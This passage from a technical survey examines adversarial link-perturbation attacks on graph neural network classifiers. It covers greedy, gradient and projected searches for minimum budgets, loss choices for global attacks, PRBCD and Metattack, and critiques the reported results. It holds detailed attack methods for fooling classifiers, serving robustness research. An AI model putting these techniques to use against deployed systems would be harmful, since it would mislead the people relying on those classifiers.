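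At the unequal prices, the two kinds of three-change solution cost 9 and 7. The lowest-cost successful attack uses four changes and costs 6. The attacker deletes all three neighbours, which leaves the node's own +2, and adds one neighbour that contributes −3. The perturbation with the fewest changes is therefore not the one with the lowest cost. The minimum cost of 6 still lies between 3 and 9, the bounds for a node that needs three changes at these prices.

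Suppose the attacker can also make one feature change that lowers the node's own score by 4. If every change costs 1, the feature change and one addition bring the sum to −1, so the minimum budget drops to 2. With the unequal costs, combining the feature change with two deletions, of the links to the +2 neighbour and one of the +1 neighbours, costs less than combining it with an addition. If the feature change costs p, the total is p + 2. The best attack that changes only links costs 6, so the feature change lowers the minimum budget only if p is below 4.

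### When a larger budget makes a search fail

A heuristic solver can fail at one budget even though it succeeds at a smaller one. Suppose p is 8 for the same node and the attack is greedy, so at each step it makes the change that lowers the sum most without exceeding the remaining budget.

With a budget of 7, the feature change exceeds the budget, so the attack adds two links and deletes the +2 neighbour. This brings the sum to −2, and the attack succeeds. With a budget of 8, the attack makes the feature change, because no other change lowers the sum by as much as 4. This uses up the budget and leaves the sum at 2, so the attack fails. A budget of 9 also allows one deletion, which brings the sum to 0, but the attack still fails. With a budget of 10 or more, it succeeds again.

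Binary search between 0 and 16 would start at 8, where the attack fails, and discard every smaller budget. It would then try 12, 10 and 9, and report a minimum of 10. But the same greedy attack can succeed at 7, and the true minimum is 6. A simple safeguard is to try budgets in increasing order and keep the smallest successful perturbation, because a perturbation that fits a budget of 7 also fits budgets of 8 and 9. That would give 7, which is closer but still too high.

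In experiments, heuristic attacks can also do less damage when given a larger budget. *Momentum Gradient-based Untargeted Attack on Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2023) studies hypergraphs, where one link can join more than two nodes. As the budget rose, two attacks restricted to high-degree nodes did more damage at first and then less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats any fall in success at a larger budget as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. It also recommends a binary search over budgets for each example, but this is sound only for attacks that pass that check.

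The budget a search finds can equal the minimum or exceed it, sometimes by a wide margin. For one defended classifier of handwritten digits, Pintor and colleagues report that an older attack needed a median of 94 changed pixels, while their own needed 5. An attack's failure at a given budget therefore does not prove that the node is safe at that budget. Proving that would take a certificate.

### Minimum-cost attacks on images, and why links are different

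The minimum-budget problem came to graphs from image classification, where an image is a list of pixel values and the cost of a perturbation is usually a norm such as L2. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) compares the fixed-budget and minimum-budget problems and explains why the second is harder. An attack can enforce a cap on cost by shrinking any perturbation that is too large, but there is no comparably simple way to turn a perturbation that fails into one that fools the classifier.

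Earlier attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, avoided the constraint by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term for misclassification. The weight is hard to choose, because the attack fails if misclassification counts for too little and makes a larger perturbation than necessary if it counts for too much. On handwritten digits, Rony and colleagues found that the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000, so the attack had to search for it for each image.

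Their alternative, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), keeps an explicit budget ε and adjusts it at each iteration. An iteration moves the image along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and rescales the total perturbation to length ε. DDN then multiplies ε by 1 + γ if the current image still gets the right label and by 1 − γ otherwise, where γ is now a small step size. With γ = 0.05, crossing the boundary and returning multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the perturbation slowly shrinks while the image stays near the boundary. DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under ten minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

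DDN works only with L2. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) returned to weighted penalties in a faster form that works with many distances. Pintor and colleagues instead extended the moving budget to L0, L1 and L∞ in their fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack. Always stretching a perturbation to length ε hampers the search under norms that favour few changes, so FMN shrinks only perturbations that exceed the budget. For L0, it keeps the ε largest pixel changes and drops the rest. Although FMN is designed to find minimum perturbations, it matched or beat a standard fixed-budget attack in all six comparisons at preset budgets on ImageNet.

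L0 is the closest image counterpart to counting changed links. *σ-zero* (2024), a later L0 attack, describes it as the least studied of these norms because it is neither convex nor differentiable. Links add a further difficulty because each is either present or absent, whereas an L0 image attack can change each pixel it chooses by any amount.

Changing a small budget by a few per cent therefore achieves nothing. A budget of 3 multiplied by 1.05 is 3.15, which still allows only three link changes. There is also usually no perturbation exactly on the boundary for the search to converge to. In the worked example with unit costs, the lowest sum jumps from 0 to −3 with the third change. Zhang and colleagues are using an analogy when they describe their search as ending where the boundary is tangent to a sphere around the node, because whole-link changes form separate points.

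Gradient methods avoid this by allowing fractions of a link during the search and rounding afterwards. In the example, 2.1 additions would bring the sum to −0.3, so any budget slightly above 2 appears to be enough. But rounding down to two additions fails, and rounding up requires three.

Allowing fractional changes makes the cap convex only if the cap applies to the sum of the fractions, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as convex. A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. If the cap instead counts changed links and allows only one, flipping either link a or link b is allowed, but the midpoint flips half of each and so exceeds the cap by changing two links. MiBTack keeps the moving budget of DDN and FMN but changes it by at least one whole link at a time.

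## Searching for the cheapest change that flips one node

An attacker who changes only a Cora node's own links can flip any of 2,484 possible links, which gives roughly 10⁷⁴⁸ possible perturbations, too many for any search to test. Practical methods look for one perturbation that works and report its cost, called the found budget, which may exceed the minimum. The methods below assign a cost of 1 to each link added or deleted, so the total cost is the number of flips. Most of these methods need white-box access.

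### Greedy search

Greedy search builds a perturbation one flip at a time. It computes the target's margin after each allowed flip, makes the flip that gives the lowest margin, and repeats this on the altered graph until the margin is negative.

If those margins are exact and the classifier initially labels the node correctly, greedy search finds the minimum budget whenever it stops after one or two flips. At least one flip is always needed, and greedy search makes a second only if the best single flip has failed. It can overestimate the budget only when it uses three or more flips.

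Suppose a node has total scores of 6 for its correct class A, 3 for class B and 1 for class C, so its margin is 3. The attacker can link it to one node that adds 2 to B's score, to several nodes that each add 0.5 to B's score, or to two nodes that each add 3 to C's score. The table compares greedy search with the best pair of links.

| Flips made | Greedy choice | Margin | Best pair | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
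| 0 | | 3 | | 3 |
| 1 | +2 to B | 1 | +3 to C | 2 |
| 2 | +0.5 to B | 0.5 | +3 to C | −1 |
| 3 | +0.5 to B | 0 | | |
| 4 | +0.5 to B | −0.5 | | |

Greedy search adds the strong B link first because that lowers the margin to 1, while a first C link lowers it only to 2. It then needs three weak links to flip the node, so it finds a budget of 4 when the true minimum is 2. The margin depends only on the strongest wrong class, so it doesn't reflect most of the first C link's progress until the second C link is added.

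Greedy search would always find the minimum if there were only two classes, every flip counted equally toward the budget, and the flips' effects on the margin added up. In a GCN the effects don't simply add up, because each new link reduces the weight of the others, and ReLU can cancel one new neighbour's effect until a second neighbour is added.

### How Nettack scores a flip

Running the full classifier once for every possible flip is slow. Nettack instead scores flips on the linearised GCN, softmax(Â²XW), where there is an exact shortcut. Link changes leave XW alone, so only row v of Â² needs updating. This row holds the weight of every node in the target v's scores. If D is a node's degree plus one, the weight of node w is

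[Â²]_vw = (1 / √(D_v D_w)) · Σ_k 1/D_k,

where the sum runs over every node k that is at most one link from both v and w (each node is zero links from itself). These are the nodes through which w's features can reach v in two rounds of mixing.

For example, suppose the attacker links the target to a node u, so that the target has three links and u has two. If u's other neighbour, w, has no other links, its features can reach the target only through u, with a weight of 1/(3 · √(4 · 2)), or about 0.12.

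Flipping the link between two nodes m and n changes only D_m and D_n, and affects at most two terms of the sum, those for k = m and k = n. Zügner and colleagues can therefore compute each new weight from the old one in a fixed number of operations. They multiply the old weight by √(D_v D_w) to recover the sum, replace the affected terms, and divide by the new square root. Multiplying the updated row by XW then gives the target's class scores after the flip. Most of the row is zero, because only nodes within two links of the target can have nonzero weights. In their experiments, Nettack's running time grew in proportion to the number of flips.

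Nettack's scores are exact for the linearised model but only estimates for the classifier under attack. The original attack kept making changes until it had used up a fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues turned it into a minimum-budget search by stopping it as soon as the target's label changed, or after 1,000 flips.

### Scoring flips by gradient

FGA, another greedy attack, works on the target classifier itself. It treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a real number and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to that entry. One backward pass through the network scores every possible edge flip. FGA makes the flip with the best score, then recomputes the derivatives.

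A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but a flip changes an entry by a whole unit. Suppose a classifier averages a node's own score of 1 with its neighbours' scores of 2 and 0, which gives 1. Deleting the link to the neighbour with score 2 lowers the average by 0.5, while adding a neighbour with a score of −0.5 lowers it by 0.375. The derivatives predict drops of 0.33 for the deletion and 0.5 for the addition, so a gradient attack would choose the addition even though the deletion lowers the average more. In this example the derivatives underestimate the effect of deletions and overestimate the effect of additions, and the error shrinks as the node gets more neighbours.

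Zügner and colleagues plotted derivatives against the actual changes in loss and found that the two often disagreed, sometimes in sign. A gradient attack was nearly as effective as Nettack on Cora but much weaker on Polblogs. When the budget was the target's degree plus two, a retrained GCN still classified 3% of the Cora targets correctly after the gradient attack, compared with 1% after Nettack. On Polblogs the figures were 41% and 6%.

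Averaging the derivative over the whole path from an absent link to a present one reduces this error but takes many passes through the network. *Complex network effects on the robustness of graph convolutional networks* measures the average budget that greedy attacks need over 25 random targets. In its tests, IG-FGSM, which averages the derivative this way, produced no results within 24 hours per trial on any of the four graphs, and FGA also ran out of time on Pubmed. These attacks changed links between other nodes, so they had many more candidate links than attacks on the target's own links.

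### Allowing fractions of a link

Greedy search undoes an earlier flip only if that is the best next step. The projected-gradient attack in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* instead adjusts all flips together. It works under a fixed budget ε rather than minimising the budget, but MiBTack builds on it.

The attack gives each possible flip i a variable s_i, which is 1 if the attacker makes the flip and 0 otherwise. It then relaxes the problem by letting s_i take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 on an absent link, for example, puts 0.3 in the adjacency matrix. The loss now changes smoothly with s, so the attack can follow its gradient:

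a = s − η · ∇f(s),

where f is the attack loss and η the step size. The new point a may contain values outside the range from 0 to 1, or their sum may exceed ε. The attack therefore projects it, which means replacing it with the closest allowed point.

The projection first sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the sum is then at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it goes back to the original vector a, subtracts the same number μ from every entry, and clips again, with μ chosen so that the sum is exactly ε. Take a = (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.2) and ε = 1. Clipping alone leaves a sum of 2, but subtracting μ = 1/3 first gives about (0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0), which sums to 1. The attack finds μ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, so even high precision takes only a few dozen quick steps.

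After the last iteration, the attack has to convert the fractional values s_i into whole link flips. It treats each s_i as a probability, draws several random sets of flips, discards those that exceed the budget, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In the example, about 24% of draws would contain two or more flips, exceeding the budget of 1, and another 26% would contain none. The outcome is random, and the attack can miss a good set of flips if those flips have low probabilities.

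This method can find combinations that greedy search misses, but it can still have the problem in the A, B and C example. If the loss is the margin, the gradient at the clean graph reflects only the strongest wrong class, B. Links to C nodes don't affect the margin there, so their variables stay at zero.

### MiBTack, step by step

MiBTack searches for a minimum budget by repeatedly improving the perturbation under the current budget Δ, then lowering Δ if the perturbation works and raising it if not. The version below follows Zhang and colleagues' description in words because their printed algorithm contains errors. The gradient step moves the margin up instead of down, the formula for the starting class contradicts the description, and the main loop has a condition that would prevent it from starting.

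Let δ_u be the variable for flipping the link between the target and node u, and let L be the target's probability margin. The search starts with Δ = 1.

1. **Choose a starting direction.** For each wrong class, find the single flip that most reduces the gap between the correct class and that class. Start from the flip for the class whose gap fell the most.
2. **Take a gradient step.** Compute the gradient g of L at the current fractional graph, and replace δ with δ − α · g / ‖g‖₂. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step the same size, α.
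3. **Keep at most Δ flips.** Let μ be the (Δ + 1)-th largest entry. Subtract μ from every entry, then clip to the range from 0 to 1.
4. **Test whole links.** Turn every non-zero entry into a full flip and run the classifier on the resulting graph.
5. **Change the budget.** If the classifier gets the node wrong, store the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and lower Δ to min(Δ − 1, Δ(1 − β)). Otherwise raise Δ to max(Δ + 1, Δ(1 + β)).
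6. **Repeat.** Once the node has crossed the boundary, allow a limited number of further iterations, with α and β gradually shrinking. Stop early if the stored perturbation has only one flip.

By default, α starts at 1, β at 0.1, and the search allows 800 further iterations after the first crossing.

In the A, B and C example, the best link to a B node reduces the gap between A and B by 2, from 3 to 1. The best link to a C node reduces the gap between A and C by 3, from 5 to 2. MiBTack therefore starts with a link to a C node. C's score is now 4, higher than B's, so the gradient favours the other C link. The table shows the next three iterations, using raw scores in place of probabilities. Each pair of numbers gives the values for the two C links.

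| Budget Δ | After gradient step | After step 3 | Margin with whole links | Next Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (1.71, 0.71) | (1, 0.71) | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1.71, 1.41) | (0.29, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The second iteration finds the best pair, and the search stores it. It then keeps trying smaller budgets until its iterations run out.

For the same vector (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.2) and a budget of 1, step 3 gives (0.2, 0, 0, 0), which keeps only one flip, whereas the 2019 projection spreads the budget over three. MiBTack can therefore test one definite set of flips at every iteration, without random draws. After μ is subtracted, a flip that scored only slightly above the best excluded one is left with a small value, which makes it easy to replace at the next step. If μ is negative, subtracting it raises every entry and can turn on a flip that would help the classifier,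 so a safe implementation would set μ to at least zero.

The choice of starting class is a shortcut. The exact method would run a complete minimum-budget attack towards every wrong class, which Zhang and colleagues consider too slow. The class whose gap drops most after one flip may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose one flip reduces the gap to class B from 0.22 to 0.03, and another reduces the gap to class C from 0.58 to 0.30. The rule picks C because its gap drops more, even though the gap to B is nearly closed. Dividing each class's starting gap by its drop, to estimate how many flips it needs, might work better.

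The percentage β has no effect at small budgets. With β = 0.1, a budget of 4 always changes by 1, and the percentage matters only above 10. Unsurprisingly, the results hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues varied β between 0.005 and 1. The step size α mattered more. If it is too small, the fractional values stay close to zero, so the gradient is computed on a nearly clean graph, while the test in step 4 uses whole links. The search usually settled within 200 iterations.

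### How many flips it needed

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 randomly chosen test nodes on each of four graphs. They used three classifiers: a two-layer GCN, its linearised form (SGC), and APPNP. The attacker knew the model's weights, could change only the target's own links, and left the model fixed. The table gives the total number of link flips for the GCN. All four searches made it misclassify every target.

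| Graph | FGA | Nettack | MiBTack without step 1 | MiBTack | MiBTack flips per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 384 | 357 | 364 | 330 | 1.3 |
| Citeseer | 484 | 438 | 459 | 444 | 1.8 |
| Polblogs | 2,038 | 2,011 | 1,967 | 1,961 | 7.8 |
| Pubmed | 357 | 354 | 353 | 348 | 1.4 |

The number of flips per target may understate how hard the nodes are to attack, because the targets were a random sample of test nodes and the paper mentions no filter for nodes that the GCN already misclassified. If a fifth of the Cora targets were misclassified from the start and needed no flips, the other 200 needed 1.65 flips each on average.

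Which individual links an attack changes matters far more than which class it links the target to. One of the simpler attacks in the comparison removes random links between the target and nodes of its own class, and adds links to random nodes of the most likely wrong class. It needed 1,171 flips on Cora, about three and a half times as many as MiBTack.

On Cora, removing the one-flip trials in step 1 raised the total by 34 flips. Replacing the projected search with greedy search raised it by 55, to 385. The trials generally helped more on datasets with more classes. They reduced the total by 9% on Cora, which has seven classes, by 3% on Citeseer, which has six, and by 1% on Pubmed, which has three. On Polblogs they saved only six flips out of 1,967. Polblogs has two classes, so there is only one wrong class to move towards, and the trials cannot improve the direction.

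The test without projected search appears to nearly repeat the comparison with FGA, so it adds little independent evidence. Its totals were 385, 484, 2,038 and 357, which match FGA's on three graphs and differ by one on Cora.

### Is MiBTack better than greedy search?

Zhang and colleagues say that MiBTack finds minimum perturbations and beats all the other attacks in most cases. The comparison with the older projected-gradient attacks is unfair, because those attacks were given a budget equal to each target's degree. Their higher totals are evidence that degree is a poor guide to how many flips a node needs, not that MiBTack searches better. A fair test would raise the older attacks' budget one flip at a time and record the smallest budget that succeeds for each target, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

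The greedy attacks are a fairer comparison because they also stop as soon as the label changes, and their totals are close to MiBTack's. On the GCN, MiBTack used 8% fewer flips than Nettack on Cora, about 2% fewer on Polblogs and Pubmed, and six more flips on Citeseer. Nettack seems to have done slightly better on Pubmed with the other two classifiers, needing 359 flips to MiBTack's 364 on SGC and 514 to 527 on APPNP. Neither method has a clear lead on Pubmed, because these gaps are small and the paper gives one total per setting with no range over repeated runs.

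MiBTack's clearest advantage was on Cora with APPNP, where it needed 507 flips and the better greedy attack needed 679. That is 25% fewer, or about 0.7 fewer flips per target. The paper reports an average reduction of 60 or more flips per setting, which is about a quarter of a flip per target.

The paper attributes MiBTack's advantage to greedy search accumulating errors over many flips, and it cites Polblogs as the graph with the largest improvement. For the GCN, MiBTack saved the most flips on Polblogs but not the largest percentage. It saved 50 of 2,011 flips (2.5%) on Polblogs and 27 of 357 (7.6%) on Cora. If errors built up with every flip, the percentage saved should be larger on Polblogs, where each target needs about six times as many flips as on Cora. Greedy search may do relatively well on Polblogs because the graph has only two classes, which rules out the kind of mistake in the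 A, B and C example.

A better search also has little room to improve on the results for the citation graphs. If the GCN classified all 250 Cora targets correctly at first, each needed at least one flip. Since the total was 330 flips, at least 170 targets then needed exactly one, which no method can improve on. An attacker could even find these flips by brute force. Testing every possible single flip on a Cora node takes 2,484 runs of the classifier, about three times MiBTack's default limit of 800 further iterations. If none of them works, any pair of flips that succeeds is a proven minimum.

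Attacks that take gradients through a dense adjacency matrix are hard to scale to large graphs because the memory they need grows with the square of the number of nodes. For Pubmed, the matrix already has about 390 million entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining MiBTack with PRBCD, an attack that updates a random block of possible links at a time, but leave this to future work.

### Retrained and defended classifiers

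Retraining can undo a perturbation that stops just past the boundary, but most of MiBTack's perturbations survived it on Cora and Citeseer. Accuracy on the targets stayed close to zero after Zhang and colleagues retrained each classifier on the altered graph. They use a stricter margin to guard against the uncertainty that retraining introduces. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* instead includes retraining in the search, alternating between changing the links and updating the model's weights in response. No one seems to have combined this approach with a moving budget.

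Defended classifiers were harder to fool at first. JacGCN removes links between nodes that share only a small fraction of the features that either has. Flips that fooled the ordinary GCN on every Cora target left JacGCN with an accuracy of about 70%. RGCN, which uses attention weights to limit the influence of suspicious inputs, also recovered much of its accuracy.

The perturbations in that test were designed for a different model. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the search to links that would survive JacGCN's filter, or used RGCN's own gradients, accuracy fell sharply again, in some cases to zero, with only slightly more link flips. Most of the apparent robustness came from testing the defences with the wrong attack. A minimum budget measured on an undefended GCN is a poor guide to the budget for a defended one, so the search has to be run again with the defence in place.

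### Found budgets and confidence

The budgets MiBTack finds correlate only loosely with node degree. Zhang and colleagues also compared them with the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class. They sorted nodes by budget, divided them into ten equal groups, and computed each group's average confidence and accuracy. Both rose with the budget. The GCN was overconfident about the nodes that were easiest to attack and underconfident about the more robust ones.

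The method itself probably produces part of the rise in accuracy, because the attack measures success against the true label. A node that the GCN already gets wrong needs no real attack and falls into the lowest groups. Ties are also a problem on a graph like Cora, where most of the budgets found are 1. Several of the ten groups would contain nodes with the same budget, and any difference between those groups would come from the order in which the tied nodes were sorted.

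### Searching without access to the model

An attacker who can only query the model has no gradients to follow. Greedy search still works, but it needs thousands of queries per step on Cora. Zhang and colleagues name black-box attacks as future work. *ATEX-CF*, which needs access to the model, and Lan and Yuan's black-box injection attack are both single-target methods from 2026, and both still fix their budget caps in advance.

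Lan and Yuan's main experiment nevertheless gives some exact minimum budgets. It allows the attacker to inject one node with one link, which is the smallest injection that can affect the target. Every node that the attack flips therefore has a minimum budget of one node and one link, whatever features the new node needs. To find the minimum budget for the remaining targets, one could rerun the attack with a second link or a second node, trying the option with the smaller budget first, and keep the first success.

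## Sharing one budget among many nodes

A global attack has one budget, Δ, for the whole graph, and its aim is to flip as many predictions as possible. For link changes at unit cost, with A′ as the altered adjacency matrix, the problem is

maximise Σ_v 1[the classifier gets v wrong on A′] subject to (links changed) ≤ Δ.

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum usually runs over the test nodes.

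The formula doesn't specify how much of Δ goes to each node. An attacker can first pick targets by degree and margin, as Zhu and colleagues do, but most global attacks follow a gradient instead. The count of wrong predictions has no useful gradient, because a very small change to one entry of the matrix almost never changes a node's predicted class. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth substitute, the attack loss, which sums a loss ℓ over the nodes. The choice of ℓ determines how the attack divides the budget among them.

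### How the loss divides the budget

A gradient attack gives every possible link flip a score, the derivative of the total loss. With two classes, the loss at a node depends only on its margin, and the score is

Σ_v (weight of v) × (drop in v's margin per unit of the flip).

The weight of v is the rate at which ℓ rises as v's margin falls, and it depends on the loss. The second factor depends on the graph and the classifier, and is larger for nodes with few links.

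Suppose one flip would lower the margin of an already misclassified node by 0.5, and another would lower the margin of a correctly classified node by the same amount, enough to misclassify it. If the loss weights the first node by 0.9 and the second by 0.3, the attack makes the first flip, which uses one unit of budget and leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Why cross-entropy wastes changes

Many global attacks maximise cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers are usually trained to minimise. For a node whose correct class has probability p, cross-entropy is −ln p. In *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) trace the wasted budget to the derivative of −ln p, which has size 1/p. This is 10 for a node at p = 0.1 and 2.5 for a node at p = 0.4. In a graph with seven classes, a node at p = 0.1 must already be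 misclassified, because the largest of seven probabilities is at least 1/7.

The problem gets worse as the attack proceeds, because each change that lowers a node's p also raises its factor. In Liu and colleagues' two-class example, deleting a link between two nodes lowers one node's p from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves the other's at 0.6. The first node is now misclassified, so the attack should move on to the second. But the first node's factor is 5 and the second's is 1.67, so the attack gives more weight to the first.

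The factor 1/p overstates the imbalance, because p barely moves when it is already low. If z is the logit of the correct class, p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). The weight per unit of logit is therefore

(1/p) · p(1 − p) = 1 − p,

which is 0.9 for the node at 0.1 and 0.6 for the node at 0.4. The ratio is 1.5 to 1, not 4 to 1. In the two-class example the weights are 0.8 and 0.4. Link changes act on p through the logits, so these weights are the better guide. They still favour nodes that the attack has already flipped.

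Liu and colleagues' attack, GraD, lowers p instead of ln p, which removes the factor 1/p. They say this makes all nodes equally important to the attacker, which is true per unit of probability. Per unit of logit, however, a node's weight is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. The two nodes in the example now have weights of 0.16 and 0.24, so the attack correctly prioritises the one it hasn't flipped.

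The waste also appears in experiments. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on Pubmed with a budget of 1% of the links. When the attack maximised cross-entropy, it used much of that budget on nodes that were already misclassified. In some of their runs on directed graphs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level, while cross-entropy kept rising.

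### Smallest margins first

Geisler and colleagues also derive what a good loss should do, starting from two premises:

1. The attacked nodes are independent, so a change that affects one of them doesn't affect another.
2. The number of changes needed to flip a node depends only on its margin, and increases with it.

The attacker should therefore flip the node with the smallest positive margin, then the next smallest, until the budget runs out. The proof is an exchange argument. If a plan includes a node with a larger margin and leaves out one with a smaller margin, replacing the first with the second uses no more of the budget and flips just as many nodes. Suppose five nodes need 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6 changes and Δ is 8. Taking them in order flips four nodes, while any plan that includes the node needing 6 changes flips at most three.

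An attacker who knew every node's minimum budget would need only the first premise, because they could sort the nodes by budget. Finding the minimum budget takes a search, but the second premise lets the attacker use the margin instead, which takes one run of the classifier. The second premise is only roughly true, since the minimum budget also depends on degree, so Geisler and colleagues give a second version in which the required budget rises with the margin only on average.

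Sorting nodes precisely may matter little when the budget is small. For a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues report that one change was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins. That is about 640 nodes, while a 5% budget allows about 400 changes. If the nodes were independent, attacking any 400 of these would work equally well, so the loss would only have to keep the attack within this group.

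By this argument, a loss should ignore misclassified nodes and, among correctly classified nodes, give more weight to those with smaller margins. Cross-entropy still gives weight to misclassified nodes. The CW loss, based on Carlini and Wagner's image attack, ignores them but weights all correctly classified nodes equally. In the worst case, an attack using it could spend the whole budget on confident nodes without causing any to be misclassified.

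Geisler and colleagues propose two replacements. Masked cross-entropy is the average cross-entropy over the nodes that are still correctly classified, and it meets both conditions when there are two classes. The tanh margin is −tanh(m), where m is the logit margin. The table shows a node's weight at four logit margins in the two-class case. Only the ratios within a row matter.

| Loss | m = −3 | m = −1 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
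|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| CW | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| GraD | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The tanh margin is designed to violate the first condition. In a projected-gradient attack, the projection keeps subtracting the same amount from every flip's value. If a node's weight drops to zero as soon as it crosses the boundary, the flips that moved it there no longer gain value to offset the subtraction, and the node drifts back. Geisler and colleagues saw nodes oscillate around the boundary for this reason. With the tanh margin, a node keeps some weight just after it crosses, so those flips keep gaining value until the node is safely past the boundary.

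GraD's loss is nearly the same function. With two classes, p = ½ + ½ tanh(m/2), so lowering p is equivalent to lowering a tanh margin stretched by a factor of two.

The next table shows the accuracy Geisler and colleagues report for a GCN on Cora-ML after attacks with four of the losses. Accuracy on the clean graph was 82.7%.

| Loss | Greedy, 1% | Greedy, 5% | Greedy, 10% | Projected gradient, 1% | Projected gradient, 5% | Projected gradient, 10% |
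|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.4 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 72.0 |
| CW | 81.4 | 75.7 | 70.9 | 81.8 | 78.4 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 79.5 | 71.3 | 64.1 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| Tanh margin | 80.1 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

With greedy search, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy at least twice as much as cross-entropy at every budget. With projected gradient, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy slightly less than cross-entropy at a 10% budget, which fits the account of oscillation. The tanh margin was clearly the best loss for projected gradient.

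At a budget of 1%, greedy search with masked cross-entropy lowered the GCN's accuracy by 3.2 points, or about 80 test nodes for about 80 changed links. At 10%, it flipped only about 0.6 nodes per changed link. This decline would be expected if the attack flips the easy nodes first.

The new losses were not always more effective. Geisler and colleagues chose perturbations on an undefended GCN, then applied them to Soft Median GDC, a defended model that limits the influence of unusual neighbours. Projected gradient did more damage with cross-entropy than with the tanh margin, reducing accuracy to 74.5% rather than 75.8% at a 10% budget, and to 68.4% rather than 71.6% at 25%. Pushing a node far past one model's boundary wastes budget if that model is the victim, but it may help if the victim's boundary lies elsewhere.

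Starting with small-margin nodes also helps less when the budget is very large, because the attack eventually has to flip confident nodes too. On arXiv, a citation graph with 169,000 papers, a loss that weights all correctly classified nodes equally did slightly better than the tanh margin loss once the budget exceeded 7.5% of all links. Only 29% of the nodes were targets, so the budget per target was unusually large.

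### When one link affects several nodes

The independence assumption fails whenever one link affects several attacked nodes. In an undirected graph, a new link changes the inputs of both nodes it connects, and a second GCN layer passes the effect on to their neighbours.

Suppose Δ is 1 and three nodes, a, b and c, have margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. One link would flip a, but no other node. Nodes b and c belong to different classes, so a link between them pulls each towards the other's class and flips both. An attack that starts with the smallest margin flips one node, when the same budget could have flipped two. Links added to the same node also weaken each other's effect.

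A gradient attack partly accounts for this. The score of a flip sums over every node it affects, so the score for the link between b and c includes its effect on both. Attacking nodes one at a time from a sorted list would miss this combined effect. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, reject this approach partly for that reason and partly because it requires solving a separate problem for each node.

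Geisler and colleagues found that the choice of loss mattered most with small budgets on directed graphs. On undirected graphs, both cross-entropy and the tanh margin also ended up changing links at confident nodes, and the differences between losses shrank as budgets grew.

### PRBCD

An attack on the whole graph has to consider links between any two nodes. On Pubmed, a projected-gradient attack that stores a value for every possible link needs around 20 GB of memory. arXiv has about 14 billion possible links, and the adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB.

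Geisler and colleagues' solution is projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD), which works on a random sample of the possible links and keeps replacing the unpromising ones:

1. Draw b possible links at random, with b larger than Δ, and give each flip a value close to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for these flips only, and take a step.
3. Project the values onto the budget Δ, as in the 2019 projected-gradient attack.
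4. Keep the flips with positive values and replace the rest with new random ones. If more than half are positive, replace the half of the sample with the lowest values.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing flips and fine-tune the values of those that remain.
6. Convert the values into whole flips by trying the Δ highest, then some random draws.

The extra memory grows with b rather than with the square of the number of nodes. On Cora-ML, PRBCD was at least as strong as the version that stores every possible link, leaving a GCN with 64.5% accuracy at a 10% budget, compared with 66.2% for that version. On arXiv, training the classifier for 500 rounds and attacking it for another 500 took less than two minutes in total.

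A greedy variant (GR-BCD) flips the highest-scoring links in each new sample. It did slightly better on Cora-ML, at 62.2%, but it rarely reverses a flip.

On Products, a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a classifier that ignores links. Geisler and colleagues conclude that GNNs on large graphs are not robust. But 2% of the links in Products is more than a million changes, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who can make only a few thousand. PRBCD is a heuristic, so a stronger attack could lower accuracy further.

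### Metattack and retraining

Under poisoning, a link change affects both a node's inputs and the weights that the classifier learns. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2019, takes both into account. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, write its problem on two levels:

minimise ℓ_atk(θ\*, A′) over graphs A′ within the budget,

where θ\* is the set of weights that minimises ℓ_train(θ, A′).

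The lower level trains a surrogate model on the altered graph, and the upper level chooses the alterations. The attack loss ℓ_atk is the negative of a classification loss, so minimising it makes the retrained model worse.

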